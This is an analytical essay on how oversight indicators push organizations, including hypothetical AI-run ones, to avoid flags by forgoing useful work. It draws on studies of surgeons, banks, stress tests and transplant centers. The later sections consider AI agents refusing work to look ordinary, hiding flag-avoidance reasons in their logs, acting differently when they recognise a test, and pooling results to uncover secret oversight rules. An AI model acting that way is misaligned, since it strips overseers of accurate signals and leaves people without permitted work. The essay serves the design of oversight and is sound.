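Surgeons, banks and nuclear operators differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which feature of an indicator causes the harm. Comparisons within a single case are more informative. Companies near a debt limit cut investment more if they had never borrowed from their lender before, and so could expect less patience after a breach. Banks in the New York district, where outsiders had more trouble identifying a borrower, were less likely to pay extra to avoid the Federal Reserve. New York surgeons with fewer than 100 operations a year, whose figures are the noisiest, refused more patients than busier surgeons did. These results support three parts of the decision rule: organizations avoid flags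 more when a flag has worse consequences, when others are more likely to notice it, and when the measure is noisy.

When a flag has a sharp threshold, avoidance is concentrated among the organizations closest to the threshold. Borrowers cluster just inside their limits, and the companies closest to their limits cut investment the most. Organizations also avoid flags that have no sharp threshold. Banks, for example, avoid borrowing from the Federal Reserve because a loan of any size can make them look weak.

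The decision rule also implies that organizations give up more value when someone else would have received it. A surgeon who refuses a patient loses a fee, while the patient may lose years of life. A bank that avoids borrowing from the Federal Reserve pays the extra interest itself. None of the studies isolates this effect, so the claim rests on theory.

Missing records probably make refusal easier too. A transplant center can decline a kidney without telling the patient. Researchers could measure those refusals only because they had data on every offer. At nuclear plants, the shutdown count leaves out shutdowns that operators considered but did not order, so hesitation there could be rare or common.

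### Social burden

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, offer a way to measure what an overseer's caution costs people who have done nothing wrong. They study *classifiers*, rules that accept some people and reject others, such as a lender's credit-score cutoff. People can pay to change the features that the rule examines, but in this model the change doesn't make them any better qualified. The *social burden* of a classifier f is

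B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) | y = 1 ]

Here x is a person's present features, and x′ is any set of features the classifier would accept. The cost of changing from x to x′ is c(x, x′), and "min" takes the lowest cost among the acceptable changes. y = 1 restricts the calculation to qualified people, and E averages over them. Someone the classifier already accepts contributes zero. The formula includes the cost even for people who would give up rather than make the change.

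Suppose an overseer scores charities by their estimated percentage chance of being sound and clears those that reach a pass mark. Each extra point costs a charity $10,000 of useful work, and clearance is worth $200,000 to it, so gaining up to 20 points costs no more than clearance is worth. Four sound charities have scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80.

| Pass mark | Cost to each of the four charities | Social burden (average) | Lowest score that can afford to pass |
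|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | $0 | 30 |
| 60 | $100,000, 0, 0, 0 | $25,000 | 40 |
| 70 | $200,000, $100,000, 0, 0 | $75,000 | 50 |
| 80 | $300,000, $200,000, $100,000, 0 | $150,000 | 60 |

If nobody gamed the scores, the overseer would set the pass mark at 50 and clear every charity that was more likely sound than not. With gaming, a charity with only a 30% chance of being sound can pay to raise its score to 50. Moving the mark to 70 restores the original decisions, because only charities that started at 50 or above can then afford to pass. However, two of the four sound charities now have to pay to raise their scores. A mark above 70 makes the overseer's decisions worse again, because some charities that are probably sound can no longer afford to pass.

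Milli and colleagues prove that raising the pass mark never reduces the social burden, for any costs that rise as a person has further to climb, because those below the mark have further to go and nobody has less far. If the overseer gains accuracy by setting a stricter mark than would be best without gaming, the burden must rise. They therefore recommend a compromise between accuracy and burden in many settings. After a disaster, for example, an aid organization doesn't want to make needy people go to great lengths to prove their need, but false claims use up money that others need.

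The burden can also fall unevenly. An employer who treats grammatical errors as a sign of carelessness will underrate qualified non-native speakers, whose errors have another cause. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that, among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. When they assumed that each extra point was equally hard for everyone to gain, a higher cutoff widened the gap between the two groups' burdens.

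AI-run organizations could face the same problem. An AI-run charity has an innocent explanation for work at all hours that a charity run by people wouldn't have. Suppose the four charities in the table are AI-run, and four sound charities run by people score 60, 70, 80 and 90. At a pass mark of 70, the average burden is $25,000 for the human-run charities and $75,000 for the AI-run ones. Raising the pass mark to 80 increases those averages to $75,000 and $150,000, so the gap grows from $50,000 to $75,000.

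The formula leaves out part of the forgone value because it counts only the burden on the classified person or organization. If a charity gives up matches between patients and trials to raise its score, the formula counts the charity's loss but not the patients'. The theorem also assumes that the overseer keeps the same measure and moves only the pass mark. A better measure could both improve accuracy and reduce the burden.

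### Proof and the deterrence of harmless acts

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, puts numbers on the trade-off between deterring harmful acts and deterring harmless ones. A weaker standard of proof is worthwhile as long as

(harmful acts newly deterred) × (harm − benefit to the person) > (harmless acts newly deterred) × (benefit lost)

Kaplow supposes that a weaker standard raises the average penalty that someone considering a harmful act expects from 100 to 110. The people it newly deters would have gained about 105 from the act, so if the act does 300 of harm, preventing one is worth about 195. The same change raises the expected penalty for a harmless act from 10 to 12, so each harmless act it deters was worth about 11 to the person who would have done it. On these figures, the weaker standard is worthwhile if it deters fewer than about 18 harmless acts for each harmful one it prevents.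 If harmless acts are worth four times as much to everyone as to the person who does them, as in the first example of the decision rule, deterring one loses about 44 and the limit falls to about 4.

An overseer can demand stronger evidence without reducing deterrence if it examines more cases. The penalties that a looser standard adds are the ones with the weakest evidence, and they are the most likely to be mistaken. Suppose an overseer examines 20% of organizations and uses a loose standard that flags 80% of the bad ones it examines and 20% of the good ones. It then flags 16% of all bad organizations and 4% of all good ones. With a strict standard that flags 50% of the bad organizations it examines and 5% of the good ones, it could examine 32% of organizations and still flag 16% of the bad ones, but only 1.6% of the good ones. This would require 60% more examinations.

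### Changing the measure or the threshold

Some of the remedies below let more drift go unnoticed than others. The next table uses invented figures for 1,000 organizations, 50 of them drifting. Honest organizations average 0 on an indicator and drifting ones average 2, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The overseer inspects any organization that scores above 1.5.

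| Rule | Honest organizations inspected (of 950) | Drifting organizations inspected (of 50) | Drifting organizations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 1.5 | 63 | 35 | 15 |
| Threshold of 2 | 22 | 25 | 25 |
| Threshold of 1.5, standard deviation cut to 0.8 | 29 | 37 | 13 |
| Lottery with the same number of inspections | 93 | 5 | 45 |

A higher threshold spares 41 honest organizations an inspection but misses 10 more that are drifting. Lenders and Medicare made the same kind of tradeoff. A higher threshold suits an overseer who can tolerate missing some drift, as a lender can if a bankrupt borrower still repays most of the loan.

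Better risk adjustment reduces noise, so it improves both columns. Kaplow similarly describes greater accuracy as deterring more harmful acts and fewer harmless ones. The main drawback of adjustment is expense, but an overseer can also adjust too much. If officials excuse an AI company's slow reviews because its agents produce so much work, the adjustment hides the problem they are looking for. Adjustment also can't remove bad luck, which gave small programs in the transplant model a reason to refuse patients even when risk estimates were exact.

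Leaving the hardest cases out of the figures is a cruder correction, and New York's results are mixed. After the state stopped counting heart-attack patients in shock, their deaths fell faster than in other states, according to Healio, but Bangalore and colleagues found that their treatment rates rose no more than in Michigan. The state later excluded some cardiac arrest patients too. Strom and colleagues studied 26,379 heart-attack patients with cardiac arrest in New York and several other states, and found that those in New York were 21% less likely to get an angioplasty than those elsewhere before the exclusion and 18% less likely after it, a statistically insignificant change. Excluding a group also means the figures no longer warn the overseer when that group is treated poorly.

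An indicator that counts forgone value makes refusals visible. Overseers now judge American transplant centers on how often they accept organs, and AI developers measure how often their models refuse harmless requests. This gives an organization a reason to avoid needless refusals as well as harmful acceptances. Adding the indicator doesn't cause overseers to miss drift, but a drifting organization may score well on it. A charity whose agents had begun to favor quick matches over suitable ones would probably accept more patients. The overseer therefore needs to check whether the accepted cases went well, and should not let a good acceptance rate offset bad results elsewhere.

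### Changing what follows a flag

A mild first response, such as the nuclear regulator's extra inspection, does not let drift go unnoticed, but it may give an organization in serious trouble more time to do harm before the overseer takes stronger action.

Kaplow warns that lower penalties may not protect the innocent. If an authority cuts a penalty but wants the same deterrence, it has to examine more people or accept weaker evidence, and both lead to more mistaken penalties. The warning applies to people who weigh the penalty before doing harm. Drift usually happens without anyone choosing it, so a heavy penalty would deter it less, though it might make managers check their agents more carefully. For drift, a mild response that leads quickly to an inspection seems better.

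An overseer controls its own response to a flag, but not how others respond. Medicare repealed its threshold in 2019, yet transplant centers still risk losing insurance contracts, according to *Variability in clinical triggers for organ donation referrals*. Confidential reporting keeps early signs from outsiders who might overreact, but if officials ignore a report that an AI-run charity has changed its matching, hospitals will keep sending it patients. Requiring officials to either clear the organization or publish the finding by a deadline would limit this risk.

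### Secret rules, changing rules and lotteries

An overseer can also hide the rule so that nobody can game it. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyze this for stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope in a crisis. In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator sees only an imprecise estimate. The bank passes if it picks the safe asset, or if the estimate for the risky one is high enough.

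If the regulator reveals the estimate, a bank with a passing estimate buys the risky asset even when it knows the asset is bad. If the estimate stays secret, the bank risks failing. Suppose passing with the risky asset earns it $2 million and failing costs it $6 million. It buys only if the chance of passing is above 75%, so it avoids a bad asset that gives it a 30% chance, but also a good one that gives it a 70% chance. The regulator can fix this by lowering the pass mark. If the chances rise to 45% and 80%, the bank buys the good asset and still avoids the bad one.

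Leitner and Williams show that secrecy with a well-chosen pass mark is always better than full disclosure when the regulator can fit the mark to the bank. Full disclosure is better if banks differ enough and all face the same mark. In the example, a bank that loses only $1 million by failing needs a 33% chance of passing to buy the bad asset, so it avoids the asset under the harder test but buys it under the easier one. AI-run organizations are likely to vary widely, from charities to weapons suppliers, so a single secret rule may suit them badly. Partial disclosure can also be better than complete secrecy, but the regulator has to commit to a disclosure policy in advance.

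Banks have complained that they can fail a secret test however well they prepare. Leitner and Williams also cite evidence that uncertainty about mortgage rules led banks to lend less. By 2020 the Federal Reserve was publishing more about its models, including how they treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it did not fully disclose the models.

Overseers could instead change their indicators every year. This would make gaming harder but erase the record of what is normal for each organization, so overseers could miss a gradual drift over five years.

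Random inspection removes much of the incentive to look ordinary. If an overseer chooses organizations by lottery, an unusual but useful action doesn't change the chance of an inspection, and outsiders have no reason to think worse of an organization for being picked. The action is a risk to the organization only if an inspector might wrongly fault it. Kaplow's *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* treats random audits separately from other kinds of enforcement because the best standard of proof differs between them.

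But a lottery finds much less drift, a weakness that Kasiske and colleagues also found in the transplant network's proposed partial lottery. In the table, 98 random inspections find 5 drifting organizations, while 98 chosen by the indicator find 35. An overseer who inspected a tenth of all organizations at random each year would reach about 41% of them within five years. Lotteries seem most useful as a check on the indicator, because they show how often its signs appear in honest organizations and sometimes find drift that produced no sign.

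An overseer starting now could combine a small lottery with a noisy indicator that leads only to inspections, and ask each organization to keep a record of what it refused. Each part has some support, but no case has tested the combination, so there is little evidence about how the parts would work together.

### How AI-run organizations would differ

None of the documented cases involves an AI-run organization avoiding a flag, so the differences below are inferences.

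AI agents could estimate the chance of a flag more precisely than most managers can. Organizations like the small transplant centers that seem to have overestimated their risk might then forgo less value. But an organization that knows exactly which action will take it over a threshold can drop that action every time, so agents might bunch inside a threshold more tightly than borrowers do. The overseer would see many organizations just inside the threshold and learn little about which ones had trouble.

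Many organizations may run on copies of the same model, and those copies could react to a flag in the same way. Suppose five hospitals each have a 30% chance of refusing a very ill patient. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is about 0.2%. If all five use the same model and it reaches the same answer everywhere, the chance is 30%. Work that would otherwise have moved to another provider would then go undone. *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (Dogra and Rhee, 2017) describes a similar effect in a preliminary model of bank tests. Banks choose portfolios that the regulator considers safe so that they aren't wrongly labeled unsafe, and the banking system becomes less diversified.

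Copies could also uncover a secret rule sooner. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Agents in thousands of organizations could pool their results in the same way and work out what triggers a flag. If they did, an overseer could not rely on secrecy for long.

The most useful difference is that agents can leave a record of the options they considered. A hospital has no list of patients a surgeon decided not to see, but an AI-run charity could log every match its agents rejected. An inspector could read 200 rejected matches and ask a specialist which patients suited the trial. If 30 did, the inspector could estimate that about 15% of the charity's rejected matches were suitable. Companies already keep logs on this scale, although people at Anthropic read only a tiny share of its agents'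 transcripts.

The reasons in a log are less reliable than the list of rejected options. A model that learned in training to avoid flags might reject a patient without mentioning flags, just as a transplant center can remove someone from its list and record the reason as "other". If overseers punished certain reasons, agents might stop giving them.

An experiment would avoid this problem. The charity could run its agents twice on the same 10,000 past patients, once with instructions that describe the indicator and once without. If the first run produced 9,600 matches and the second 10,000, the difference would be a direct estimate of how many matches are lost because of the indicator. No one could run the same test on surgeons, because surgeons who know about a report card can't be made to forget it. The agents might still behave differently if they recognized a test, and the comparison would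 miss any habit that came from training, because it would appear in both runs.

### Whether the lost value is a fair price

Some people will think that a few lost matches or cancelled projects matter little compared with the danger of missing an AI system that has escaped human control. Kaplow's analysis partly supports this view, since greater harm favors a weaker standard of proof. If the harm in the earlier example were 30,000 instead of 300, the overseer could deter about 2,700 harmless acts for each harmful one it prevented and still do more good than harm. Kaplow also points out that when an activity is so dangerous that every operator needs inspecting, it may be better for very small operators not to start, because inspecting them would cost more than their work is worth.

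The calculation changes if some of the deterred acts would have reduced the danger. Early shutdowns by operators, more sensitive monitors and thorough searches of a company's own records all do this. Suppose each deterred act would have cut the chance of the same disaster by 1 percentage point. With a harm of 30,000, deterring the act loses 300 on top of its ordinary value of 11, and the limit falls from about 2,700 to 96. A larger disaster raises both sides of the calculation, so the limit never goes above 100. Kaplow makes a related point about criminal trials, where high stakes make both wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions worse.

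Distortion can also weaken the indicator's ability to find drift. Managers of a drifting organization often believe it is healthy, so they have the same reason as honest managers to make it look ordinary. In the table of 1,000 organizations, suppose the drifting ones cut back on unusual activity until their average score falls from 2 to 1. A threshold of 1.5 then catches 15 of the 50 instead of 35, although the drifting organizations behave no better than before. Meanwhile, the honest organizations have given up useful work to lower their own scores.

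I think losing some ordinary useful work is a reasonable trade for oversight at organizations that could do enormous damage. A defense ministry, for example, can reasonably accept slower supply decisions in return for an earlier warning. The argument for this trade is much weaker for a charity, where drift would do limited harm, and it fails for indicators that discourage organizations from finding or stopping their own problems. Before adopting an indicator, an overseer should ask whether the things a careful organization does more of would make the figure look worse. Nobody has measured how many of the acts that AI oversight might deter would be protective, but paired runs like the charity's could give an early estimate.
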